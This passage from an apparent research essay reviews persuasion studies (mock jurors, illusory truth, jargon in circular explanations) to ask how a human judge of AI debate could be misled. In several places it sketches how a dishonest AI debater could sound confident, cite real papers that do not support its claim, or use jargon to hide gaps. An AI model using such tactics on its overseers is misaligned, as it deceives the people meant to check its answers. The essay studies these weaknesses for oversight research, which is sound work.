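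These results are a problem for debate because the judge's task is almost entirely to assess argument strength in the narrow sense. Whether the encryption proof holds has little to do with what anyone would like to be true. The judge has to decide whether step 11 supports step 14, the sort of connection that readers overlooked in Nijmegen. If the classic experiments mostly measured responses to desirable outcomes, they provide less evidence than they seem to about how well people evaluate reasoning when they are motivated.

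Debate would make such a flaw much harder to miss than it was in these experiments. Nobody told the Nijmegen students that the switch to tutorials might explain the better grades, but an opposing debater would have every reason to point this out. The judge would still have to work out how much the flaw mattered, while the other debater offered reasons why it didn't.

### One process or two

In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) denied that cues and arguments persuade people in different ways. In their unimodel, both are evidence, and people draw conclusions from both by the same if-then reasoning.

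Kruglanski and Thompson give the example of an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, who says that governments should ban freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned. She learns from Dr Smith that freon does this and concludes that it should be banned. Another listener has no such view about the ozone layer but believes that experts' opinions are correct. He notes that Dr Smith is an expert and reaches the same conclusion. Petty and Cacioppo would place the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route. In Kruglanski and Thompson's view, both listeners combined a belief they already held with a new fact.

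They compare cues and arguments to two forms of the painkiller Tylenol, caplets and tablets. A caplet may contain a larger dose than a tablet, but the dose is what affects the headache. Similarly, cues and arguments are both evidence, and both vary in how relevant they seem, how complex they are and when they appear, so a cue can be complicated and an argument simple.

The unimodel suggests another reading of the classic experiments, because their cues were usually shorter and easier to use than their arguments. In the 1981 study, students could take in the name of the Carnegie Commission in a moment, while the arguments filled a speech. In Petty and colleagues' razor advertisement, recognising a famous athlete took less effort than comparing claims about the product. Students who did not care about the exam or the razor may have relied on the cue because it was easier to use. If so, a long,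 complicated account of a speaker's qualifications should have more influence on people who are motivated to work through it, and a short, simple argument should be able to persuade people who are not. Kruglanski and Thompson reported new experiments that they considered consistent with the unimodel.

In the encryption debate, the two accounts lead to different advice for B. If the judge has stopped weighing arguments, B might as well work on sounding confident. If she is using whatever evidence she can process, B should look for the shortest version of the objection that still shows what is wrong with step 14.

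Fifteen commentaries accompanied the article, including one by Petty and colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). The elaboration likelihood model already contained part of the case for two routes, as it had never treated everything about the source as a cue and everything in the message as an argument. Petty had also argued in 1994, in a passage that Kruglanski and Thompson quote, that a variable that affects people at both ends of the continuum does so through different processes. Some peripheral influences also don't look like reasoning. For example, someone may come to like a product because it keeps appearing next to pleasant things, without inferring anything from them.

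*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, a later comparison of the two models, favors Petty and Cacioppo's. It concludes that the unimodel explains nothing that the elaboration likelihood model cannot, and that distinguishing between kinds of persuasion helps explain when and how attitudes change. But because the elaboration likelihood model gives one feature several possible roles, it can fit many results after the fact. To predict anything about debate with it, researchers have to say in advance which role A's confidence will play.

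The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, presents the unimodel as agreeing with the older theories on how much people process information and differing only on whether there are two kinds of persuasion.

### Whether people choose between cues and arguments

James Stiff had raised a related objection in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (1985). He asked why someone who cares a great deal about an issue could not make more effort and consider both the arguments and the cues, and why someone who wanted to save effort would bother with either. He pointed out that the 1981 experiment showed that involved students paid more attention to the message, but not that uninvolved students paid more attention to the source.

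Stiff preferred a theory by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people's mental capacity expands as a task demands more of them. He pooled earlier studies and found that as involvement rose, the effect of supporting evidence grew steadily, while the effect of a source's credibility first rose and then fell. If people simply relied less on cues and more on arguments as they became more involved, credibility should have lost influence throughout.

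Petty and three colleagues published a reply in 1987, and Stiff and Franklin Boster wrote a rejoinder. Stiff had criticised the 1981 version of the model, which he read as forcing people to choose one route. His objection applies less to the 1986 version, which puts the two routes on a continuum. The rise and fall is also easier to explain if credentials can affect persuasion in more than one way. People who are unsure whether a message deserves their attention may use its source to decide. In a 1983 experiment by Puckett, Petty and colleagues, an attractive source made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, which suggests that people read more carefully when the source was attractive.

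Petty later listed several reasons why cues might lose influence as people think more. The arguments might make people forget the cue or might outweigh it, or people might remember it and dismiss it as irrelevant. He also suggested that people who think more might feel more confident in their assessment of the arguments and so give them more weight. If that is right, the encryption judge is poorly placed to resist A's confident tone, because she can think about step 11 for as long as she likes without reaching an assessment she trusts.

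### The version that applies to judges

Most of these disputes do not affect predictions about debate judges. A judge might still rely on A's confidence even if need for cognition had almost no effect and cues and arguments worked through a single process. The predictions require that, as arguments become harder for her to evaluate, she relies more on whatever evidence is easy to use. Petty and Cacioppo's sixth postulate implies this. So does the unimodel, because Kruglanski and Thompson hold that when motivation and capacity are low, only fairly simple evidence has an effect.

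The distinction between cues and arguments is also useful even if the judge processes both in the same way, because debaters have more control over cues than over whether their arguments are valid. With training, A can learn to sound certain about either answer, but it can't make step 14 valid. It may learn to make an invalid step look valid, however, and the Nijmegen results suggest that even readers with a stake in the answer can miss a gap in the reasoning. "Central route" should therefore mean only that the judge weighed the arguments. Whether she weighed them well is a separate question, which the classic experiments did little to answer.

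There is less evidence on ability than on motivation. Most of the experiments in these disputes varied how much people cared about an issue or compared people who liked thinking with people who didn't. Stiff did look for an effect of knowledge in the studies he pooled, and found that people who knew more about an issue were no more responsive to supporting evidence.

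## What motivated judges do when they cannot follow the evidence

A debate judge may be well paid, careful, and aware that a lot depends on her verdict, so experiments in which people had little reason to care about a message are a poor guide to how she will behave. A closer parallel is a juror in a trial that depends on scientific evidence. The juror takes her duty seriously, but when two experts contradict each other, she may be unable to tell which is right.

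### Mock jurors and technical testimony

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, paid 54 adults aged 22 to 75 from the Princeton area of New Jersey to act as jurors. A third had served on a real jury. The experimenters asked them to attend closely to the evidence and reach a rational decision. The jurors watched a one-hour trial video in groups of two to eight, then voted individually without discussing the case.

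In the fictitious case, a worker claimed that chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. The defence conceded that he had been exposed to them at work, so the jurors only had to decide whether PCBs had caused the cancer. All the evidence on this came from two professors, a biochemist testifying for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company, and neither was cross-examined.

The researchers varied the biochemist's language and credentials. In the plain version, he said that PCBs caused liver disease in several species. In the technical version, he used terms such as "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". The versions were nearly the same length, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. His strong credentials were degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. When his credentials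 were moderate, he had studied at little-known institutions and published much less. The epidemiologist always had strong credentials and used technical language.

| Biochemist's testimony | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors | Voted for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 12 | 91% | 95.9% |
| Technical | Moderate | 16 | 64% | 49.2% |
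| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 52.8% |
| Plain | Moderate | 12 | 83% | 69.6% |

When the biochemist used technical language, strong credentials raised the jurors' average estimate by 47 points. When he spoke plainly, he did slightly worse with strong credentials than with moderate ones, but chance could easily explain that difference. A measure that combined each juror's verdict with her confidence in it showed the same pattern.

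The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Cooper and colleagues report that credentials made a highly significant difference to verdicts after technical testimony (p = 0.001 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). But their percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, which gives p ≈ 0.18 on the same test. The claim that credentials mattered more with technical testimony than with plain testimony is better supported. The same counts give a chi-squared statistic of about 4.4 (p ≈ 0.04), although the paper reports 6.91.

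The probability estimates differ much more, but one of the test statistics reported for them implies more variation between jurors than a scale from 0 to 100 allows. Credentials probably mattered more when the testimony was technical, but how much more is uncertain, especially with only 12 to 16 jurors in each group.

The direction of the verdicts is also puzzling. When the biochemist had strong credentials and used technical language, he matched his opponent on both, and jurors rated the two as similarly qualified. Yet the jurors were almost certain that the worker was right, when relying on the experts' qualifications should have left them divided. Perhaps they found the worker's case more convincing from the start, and had a reason to doubt it when the biochemist's credentials were weaker. Cooper and colleagues speculate that impressive credentials and impressive-sounding language were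 more convincing together than either was alone. Whatever the reason, credentials could still affect the verdict even if two debaters had the same ones.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who heard plain testimony relied mainly on its content. Their data don't establish this, because they never varied the content. Jurors who ignored the biochemist's credentials might have been weighing his evidence or following another cue, such as how approachable he seemed.

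Afterwards, the jurors answered ten true-or-false questions, nine of them about the experts' evidence. They got 7.3 right on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing, and those who had heard the technical version did no worse. The researchers thought the scores were too high for differences to show. Alternatively, jurors who heard the technical version may have remembered what the experts said without being able to judge its worth.

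The obstacle in this experiment was vocabulary, so a patient juror with a medical dictionary could have translated the technical testimony into something close to the plain version. The encryption judge has a harder problem, because she may understand every word in step 11 and still be unable to tell whether the step is valid.

### When someone points out the flaws

Cooper and colleagues' trial had no right answer, so it could show that credentials influenced jurors but not that they led jurors to wrong verdicts. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) reworked the same PCB case so that one expert had much better evidence. The stronger study compared exposed rats with a control group, gave the exposed rats PCBs in a realistic way and had passed peer review. The weaker study had none of these strengths. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate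 if it agreed with the stronger study, which came from the worker's expert in half the trials and from the company's in the other half. Jurors who always sided with the worker out of sympathy would therefore be right only half the time.

The jurors were 192 undergraduates in 32 juries of six. Each jury was meant to have three students who scored high on need for cognition and three who scored low. All the jurors heard lawyers challenge both experts on their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Each juror gave a verdict before and after deliberating for up to half an hour.

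Salerno and colleagues combined verdict and confidence on a scale from 1, for complete confidence in the wrong verdict, to 22, for complete confidence in the right one. Jurors who had heard about the flaws were more accurate, with an estimated effect of 4.2 points in the statistical model. But the plain averages differed by only about one point, both before deliberation (16.3 for jurors who had heard about the flaws and 15.3 for the others) and after it (17.5 and 16.5). That gap is small given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 7.

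In their model, discussion also helped everyone who had heard about the flaws. Among jurors who had heard only about credentials and fees, discussion made those low in need for cognition slightly less accurate, although the decline fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Again the plain averages are less striking, rising by about 1.2 points in both conditions.

The jurors' ratings of the experts changed more. On a six-point credibility scale, jurors who had heard about the flaws gave both experts about 4.5 before deliberation. Afterwards, they gave 5.1 to the expert with the stronger study and 3.5 to the other. Among jurors who had heard only about credentials and fees, the gap after deliberation was much smaller, 4.8 against 4.4. It seems that hearing about a flaw did not lead jurors to rate the experts differently until they had discussed it, which a judge deciding a debate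 alone cannot do.

Salerno and colleagues classified 1,642 comments that jurors made about the experts and found that 80% were about the research itself and 14% about matters such as credentials and fees. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The others agreed on the wrong one or reached no agreement.

Surprisingly, juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to credentials and similar matters were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. The evidence for this at the jury level is thin, with a p-value of 0.048 and a printed 95% confidence interval that includes zero. A more detailed analysis found that jurors who already favoured the right verdict were more persuasive to their fellow jurors when they added some talk of credentials to their points about the research, but only in juries that had heard about the flaws. Jurors who favoured the wrong verdict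 became less persuasive when they did the same.

The researchers had given the two experts similar credentials, so jurors could not use credentials to tell which study was better. Salerno and colleagues suggest that talk of credentials helped persuade jurors who could not follow the criticism of the research or did not find it compelling. An honest debater may also face a judge who is not persuaded by a sound argument, and may do better if it also sounds credible. But a dishonest debater can learn to sound credible too. Talk of credentials helped in these juries because the people who used it successfully were already right, and AI debate offers no assurance that the debater who persuades the judge this way will be right.

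The idea that an opponent will expose bad science is also part of US law. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court. If some got through, the justices expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit its influence. Kovera, a psychologist, has spent much of her career testing that expectation. She describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

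In several experiments, jurors failed to notice that a study had no control group, or that something other than the supposed cause could explain its result. Cross-examination helped them recognise a missing control group, but not that a study measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave unreliable results.

Opposing experts helped even less. In experiments that Levett and Kovera published in 2008 and 2009, an opposing expert made jurors doubt both experts without helping them make better-informed decisions. In 2015, Jones and Kovera found an exception in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusion.

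A judge's general doubt is of little use in a debate. B wants the judge to see that step 14 fails. If the judge concludes only that cryptographers disagree and that neither debater can be trusted, B gains nothing from being right, and the judge still has to name a winner.

In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, cues to the quality of research also made no difference to readers' judgements of guilt. The paper warns against concluding that quality does not matter in court. Its short case summaries always favoured innocence, and nobody argued the other side.

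### What knowledge changes

If jurors have difficulty because they know too little, a better-informed audience should behave differently. An experiment by Wood and colleagues suggests how. They had 120 students list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. A week or two later, the students read an interview with a biology student who argued against environmental protection. His three arguments were either strong or weak, and each was either about 160 words long or about half that. The long versions contained more detail but essentially the same information.

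Among students who had listed fewer than four items, the long versions were about 1.5 points more persuasive than the short ones on a 15-point scale, and strong arguments did no better than weak ones. Among students who had listed more than six items, strong arguments were about 1.1 points more persuasive than weak ones, and length made almost no difference.

The least knowledgeable students still noticed which arguments were better, but this did not affect their opinion of the issue. On a scale from 1 to 15, they rated the validity of the strong arguments at about 10.5 and the weak ones at 6.4. The most knowledgeable students gave similar ratings, 10.3 and 5.8.

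Wood and colleagues suggest that these students judged the arguments by superficial features. The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while one weak argument cited a friend's father on the board of a car company. A student could see that the newspaper was the better source without knowing whether the argument was right, and might then not trust her rating enough to change her mind. Similarly, a debate judge could say that B made the better argument and still be unsure that B was right.

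These findings are less secure than they look from the averages alone. The evidence that argument strength mattered more to students who knew more was borderline (p < 0.07), and the evidence that length mattered less to them was weaker (p < 0.17). In pretesting, people who could recall more about the environment also cared more about it (correlation 0.51), so the apparent effect of knowledge could partly be an effect of interest in the subject.

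Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, avoided that problem by controlling how well people understood a message. Participants read a description of a new product attributed to either an expert or a novice inventor. One study varied how long people had to read the description, and the other varied how much relevant background they had. In both, the inventor's expertise influenced only the people who understood the description poorly.

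This is good evidence that people rely on a source because they cannot understand the message. It also suggests that modest help can be enough, since a little more time or background removed the effect. But these readers were learning about a product, and judges may be unable to follow a proof even with far more help.

In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people who could not understand a message sometimes blamed the source and so thought less of the message. In Cooper and colleagues' study, by contrast, a distinguished biochemist was more convincing when he used technical language. A judge who cannot follow A's explanation might decide that A is hiding something, or that A understands things the judge cannot. Impressive credentials may make the second conclusion more likely.

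Even experts sometimes rely on cues. Maheswaran (1994), in *Country of Origin as a Stereotype*, gave product experts and novices a product description that included its country of origin. When the description was clear, experts judged the product by its features and novices judged it by its country of origin. When the description was ambiguous, both groups used the country, though in different ways. Experts selectively attended to and remembered the features, while novices interpreted the features differently depending on the country.

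A cryptographer would therefore be a safer judge of the encryption debate, though less so where the proof gives no clear answer. For the lay judge, the novices' behaviour is more worrying. She may let A's confidence affect how she interprets step 11, and then treat her interpretation as independent evidence that A is right.

### Thinking hard in the direction of a cue

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran tested whether motivated readers do this, using a description of an answering machine called the XT-100. The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports* or Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous.

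To motivate some of the students, the researchers told them that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would matter a lot and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the other students that the group was large, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

The students rated the machine and wrote down their thoughts about the description. These thoughts let the researchers distinguish two ways the source could affect a rating. A student might rate the machine highly just because *Consumer Reports* recommended it. Or the source might change what she thought about the machine's features, and those thoughts might then raise her rating.

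Among students with little motivation, the source affected ratings directly. They rated the machine higher when the description came from *Consumer Reports*, but their thoughts about the machine did not explain the difference.

Motivated students who read clear arguments rated the machine according to those arguments, even when the source's reputation suggested a different rating. The arguments affected the ratings through the students' thoughts about the machine. When the source's reputation matched the arguments, it also affected the ratings directly.

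When the description was ambiguous, motivated students who thought it came from *Consumer Reports* had more favourable thoughts about the machine, and these thoughts affected their ratings. Chaiken and Ledgerwood add that the source also influenced the ratings directly.

This is biased processing, which depends on arguments that can be read in more than one way. Chaiken and Maheswaran made their description ambiguous by mixing strong and weak arguments, so applying their result to the encryption debate is an extrapolation. But if ambiguity depends on whether the reader can tell which way the evidence points, a valid proof can be as ambiguous to a lay judge as the mixed description was to the students.

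A related experiment, *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), put students in a happy or sad mood before they read a message from a highly credible source. Other research had suggested that sad people tend to read messages more carefully. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the sad students more than the happy ones and biased their thoughts about the message. The researchers called the test preliminary, but the result fits the idea that extra thought can increase a cue's influence when the evidence is unclear.

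When people are given no arguments, they can still produce their own to fit a cue. In the poll experiment by Darke, Chaiken and colleagues, students who would be affected by the new exam thought of reasons that favoured the majority's view, and these reasons then influenced their own opinions. The poll changed the other students' opinions directly. If asked to explain their opinions, the motivated students would have talked about the exam, even though the poll had set the direction of their thinking.

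Highly motivated judges must also want to get the answer right. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (1996) told participants that they would discuss a social issue with a partner whose opinion they already knew. Some first read stories meant to make them think about getting along with others, and some read stories about finding the truth. All then read a balanced essay on the issue. The first group expressed views much closer to the partner's, although they had listed just as many thoughts about the issue as the second group.

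A debate judge may have motives other than accuracy, such as agreeing with the other judges, pleasing the company that hired her or defending something she has already said about encryption. Paying her for correct verdicts would give her a reason to put accuracy first, but only where someone can later establish which verdict was correct. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people with these other motives usually believe they are being open-minded, so asking a judge whether she was fair would probably not reveal them.

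### What more effort can repair

Suppose the developer doubles the encryption judge's pay and gives her a week. She can look up the technical terms, reread step 9 and check whether A quoted it accurately. She may notice that A answered an easier objection than the one B made. She doesn't need to be a cryptographer to do any of this, but she could have missed it in a hurry. Ratneshwar and Chaiken's study of reading time suggests that this kind of help can reduce her reliance on the debaters' apparent expertise if her problem was a lack of time.

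By the end of the week, the judge may have narrowed the dispute to whether the limit in step 11 is tight enough. If she can't work that out, more thought will mostly produce guesses. A's confidence might lead her to think of reasons why the limit should be tight enough, and each new reason could make her more certain.

Telling a judge to be suspicious may not help either. Lawyers have strong professional reasons to find flaws in the other side's evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Kovera describes an experiment in which she and her colleagues asked lawyers how they would respond to an expert whose study was either sound or seriously flawed. 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whichever study they had read about. They rarely planned to cross-examine the expert about whether the study's design supported its conclusion, and they raised such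 questions as often about the sound study as about the flawed ones. A judge with the same habit would challenge step 11 whether or not it was valid.

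## Credentials, fluency, jargon, length and confidence as cues

The encryption judge cannot check step 11, but she can see which debater cites more cryptographers, writes more smoothly, uses more technical terms, makes more points and sounds surer. These cues persuade in different ways, and knowing the subject protects people from some more than others. It also matters whether a debater with the wrong answer can produce a cue as easily as one with the right answer.

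Language models produce many such features unprompted. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice on topics taken from Reddit. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same posts. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. The count is generous because it includes even the use of a relevant statistic as persuasion. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did the labelling. Still, a judge should expect an AI debater's prose to look well reasoned whichever answer it defends.

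Models can also persuade people without working out what those people believe. In Moore, Cooper and colleagues' *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had to get a listener to choose a particular policy out of three by revealing selected facts about them. When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did no better than chance if it could not see what the program knew or wanted. When people played the listener, o3 outperformed human persuaders, though its lead was clear only when it could see what the listener knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric may explain its success with people.

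Not every persuasive technique is effective. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). But results varied widely between studies, and the newest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now well out of date. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) found that, in five European countries, adding persuasion techniques to statements about the climate slightly reduced agreement on average. Agreement fell mainly for true statements, so an honest debater could weaken a sound case by embellishing it.

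### Credentials and borrowed authority

People give weight to credentials because experts are usually better informed, and in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial, credentials seemed to matter most when the testimony was technical. When both debaters are copies of the same model, they have the same credentials, so the judge cannot use credentials to choose between them. In consultancy only one model argues, and its good reputation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

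Debaters can reintroduce credentials by citing other people. For example, A could say that leading cryptographers consider the argument in step 11 standard. This might make the judge trust A more, but it might also make her feel that she understands the step herself.

*You Understand, So I Understand* (2025) tested this second effect with nearly 300 people, who read about scientific information that scientists supposedly did or did not understand. When scientists understood it, participants rated their own understanding higher on average (3.11 against 2.70) and felt better able to explain it (3.09 against 2.72). The differences are modest, but somebody else's understanding should not have improved theirs at all. A judge could likewise rely on the cryptographers' authority while believing she had followed the proof.

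Scientific references can make a false claim more persuasive, even to people who respect science. ScienceAlert describes four online experiments, each with 382 to 605 volunteers, that used made-up stories about a viral bioweapon and about genetically modified organisms causing cancer. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Misplaced Trust*, people who trusted science were more likely than others to believe and share the false claims when these came with scientific references. Reminding people of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the false claims.

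A specialist has some protection because she may know the cited work or find the attribution implausible. But knowledgeable people also use a source's reputation when the evidence is ambiguous, as Maheswaran found with product experts.

An AI debater can produce a citation for either answer. If the judge can look citations up, inventing one is risky for debater A, since its opponent B only has to point out that the paper does not exist. Citing a real paper that does not support A's claim is safer, because the judge may have to understand a second piece of cryptography as difficult as the first to see that A has misused it.

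### Fluency and repetition

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to read and understand. People can mistake this ease for a sign that the message is true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found in 1999 that people more often judged a statement true when the colour of its text stood out clearly from the background.

Repetition has a similar effect, perhaps because a familiar statement is easier to process. In an early experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), participants judged statements such as the claim that lithium is the lightest metal. A week later, they rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes this "illusory truth" effect as consistent and robust across decades of research.

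Distrusting the speaker does not stop familiar statements from seeming truer. In a 1992 experiment that Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques describe in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (2009), participants heard statements from a man who always lied and a woman who always told the truth. Those who remembered who had said what believed the man less than the woman, but they still rated his statements as truer than statements they had never heard.

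Moons and colleagues tested whether thinking about an argument protects people from being swayed by repetition. In their first experiment, 39 students read weak or strong arguments for a comprehensive exam, for six seconds each, then rated their agreement with these arguments and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who thought the exam was for another university agreed more with repeated arguments (4.57) than with new ones (3.78), whether the arguments were weak or strong. Among students who thought they might have to take the exam, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17 but made no reliable difference to agreement with weak ones (3.34 for new arguments and 3.20 for repeated ones).

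This suggests that people who think about a weak argument can resist the effect of hearing it twice. But the groups had only about ten students each. Students with no stake in the exam also distinguished strong arguments from weak ones at least as well as those with a stake, so it is unclear how much more those with a stake were thinking. Two other experiments also found that repetition made weak arguments more persuasive when people thought little, and that this effect faded when they thought more.

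Even if the protection is real, it depends on the judge recognising that an argument is weak. The encryption judge cannot tell whether A's claim about step 11 is weak, and she will hear it many times during a debate. B may add to the repetition, because B has to restate the claim to rebut it.

Ordinary knowledge is not a reliable defence either. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. An expert who works through a claim would presumably do better than one who only recognises it, but an expert who is able to reject a claim may not stop to do so.

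Easy prose can also change how people see their own competence. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, gave lay readers science articles written either for the public or for specialists. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgments of them. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews this and related experiments on the easiness effect. In several of them, people who had read an easier text were also less inclined to consult an expert before judging the claim.

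The effect on readers' confidence is less certain. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that removing jargon did not necessarily lead readers to overestimate their ability to judge a text, but it did make the writer seem more honest and well-meaning. Easier reading was linked to higher credibility, but readers' views of their own competence did not explain the link.

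If the easiness effect carries over to debate, judges could spend less time scrutinizing the arguments. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges decided when to end a debate. A smooth explanation of step 11 might make the encryption judge feel ready to stop just before B raises the objection that matters.

She still needs clear writing. If B explains the objection badly, she is less able to weigh it, so fluency can help her use the central route as well as serving as a cue. But a text can be easier to read because a good explanation removes an unnecessary obstacle, or because a misleading one leaves out the condition under which step 11 fails. Both feel equally easy to the judge, and models can write either kind in seconds.

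Presenting information as a chat with an AI system seems to add little to its credibility. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) found that this format did not make health information more credible overall. In every format, readers rated information that agreed with medical knowledge as more credible than misinformation. However, most people know something about health, and they may be worse at telling true claims from false ones about cryptographic bounds.

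### Jargon and irrelevant mathematics

Difficult language sometimes makes an argument less persuasive, as the persuasive effect of ease would suggest, but people can also be impressed by technical material they do not understand.

In Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012), 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of two studies from 0 to 100 based on their abstracts. One study was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects", which neither study had examined.

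| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All participants | 200 | 4.7 |

The abstract with the equation had an average advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many people still preferred the one without it. The effect was reliable only in the humanities and social science group and the "other" group. The medical group was too small to show whether there was an effect.

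The equation influenced people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as it influenced those who had read between 10 and 100. The scientists seem to have resisted it because they knew enough mathematics to see that it meant nothing there. Eriksson notes that he did not test this explanation, and that people with science degrees may differ from the rest in other ways.

He also points to a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscience experts did not. But in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment and an online study*, experts were no more accurate than non-experts at telling good explanations from bad ones. The paper suggests that experts may overestimate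 how well they understand their own field. A developer should therefore not assume that a judge with a relevant degree will recognize and discount irrelevant technical detail.

A scientific style can also make false claims more believable, though perhaps not by much. Kuru and Zhang (2026) gave false health claims a formal tone, structured reasoning, made-up statistics and a mistaken causal interpretation. This made the claims slightly more believable, but the effects on behaviour were limited and depended on the topic. Kuru and Zhang changed all these features together, so they cannot say which one mattered. The made-up statistics were also more than a matter of style, because they would have been relevant evidence if true and they misled readers who believed them about the facts.

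Readers can react to technical language in opposite ways. In interviews with older adults for *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, one person believed that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen." Another said they would look up unfamiliar medical words. Looking up words would help the encryption judge with vocabulary, but she still wouldn't know whether the limit in step 11 is tight enough.

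### How plain words and technical words can both persuade

Studies of science communication have often found that jargon makes a message less persuasive. Bullock and colleagues (2019), for example, found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process and people more resistant to persuasion.

People want more than competence from an expert. In *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility*, lay readers thought an expert who used little jargon was less competent but more honest and benevolent. They also found heavily technical information more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in one that gave advice to the public. Jargon can therefore suggest both expertise and a lack of interest in helping the reader understand.

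*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) gives the best account of when jargon helps, based on nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Cruz and Lombrozo compared complete explanations with circular ones, which merely restate what they are supposed to explain. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete one described how crushing the sugar creates static electricity, which then discharges and leads to visible light. Another version of the circular explanation added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves.

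Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points. Adding it to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points. Jargon usually made both kinds of explanation harder to understand. Circular explanations with jargon were still less satisfying than complete ones in plain words. Jargon closed less than half the gap between circular and complete explanations, based on estimates from separate groups of participants.

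Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice a gap in an explanation and then assume that the technical term fills it. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" may suppose that these mechanisms, whatever they are, connect the candles to the cancer. In line with this, participants saw fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction.

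Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. The writer's apparent expertise cannot easily explain this, because jargon made the writers of complete explanations seem like experts too. Readers did not have to understand the terms, since the effect persisted when the researchers replaced real words with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". It also persisted when they presented the explanations as social media posts.

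A plain explanation can persuade because the reader can see that nothing is missing, but jargon can also persuade by hiding gaps. A debater could learn to write plainly where its case is sound and technically where it is not. Suppose debater A writes that the bound in step 14 still holds because the attacker's influence stays small enough. The judge may notice that this only repeats the claim. If A instead writes that the bound holds "because the leakage is negligible in statistical distance", the judge may assume that the unfamiliar phrase supplies the reason.

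In a debate, B can ask what reason the phrase gives. Cruz and Lombrozo found that such questions can help. Jargon had less influence on participants' ratings of a circular explanation when they tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could have helped them answer. Trying to write their own explanation also lowered their satisfaction with jargon-filled circular explanations by about 0.4 points. But the participants read only a short text, whereas A can answer B's question with another technical phrase, and the judge then has to notice the gap in that answer too.

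### Length and the number of arguments

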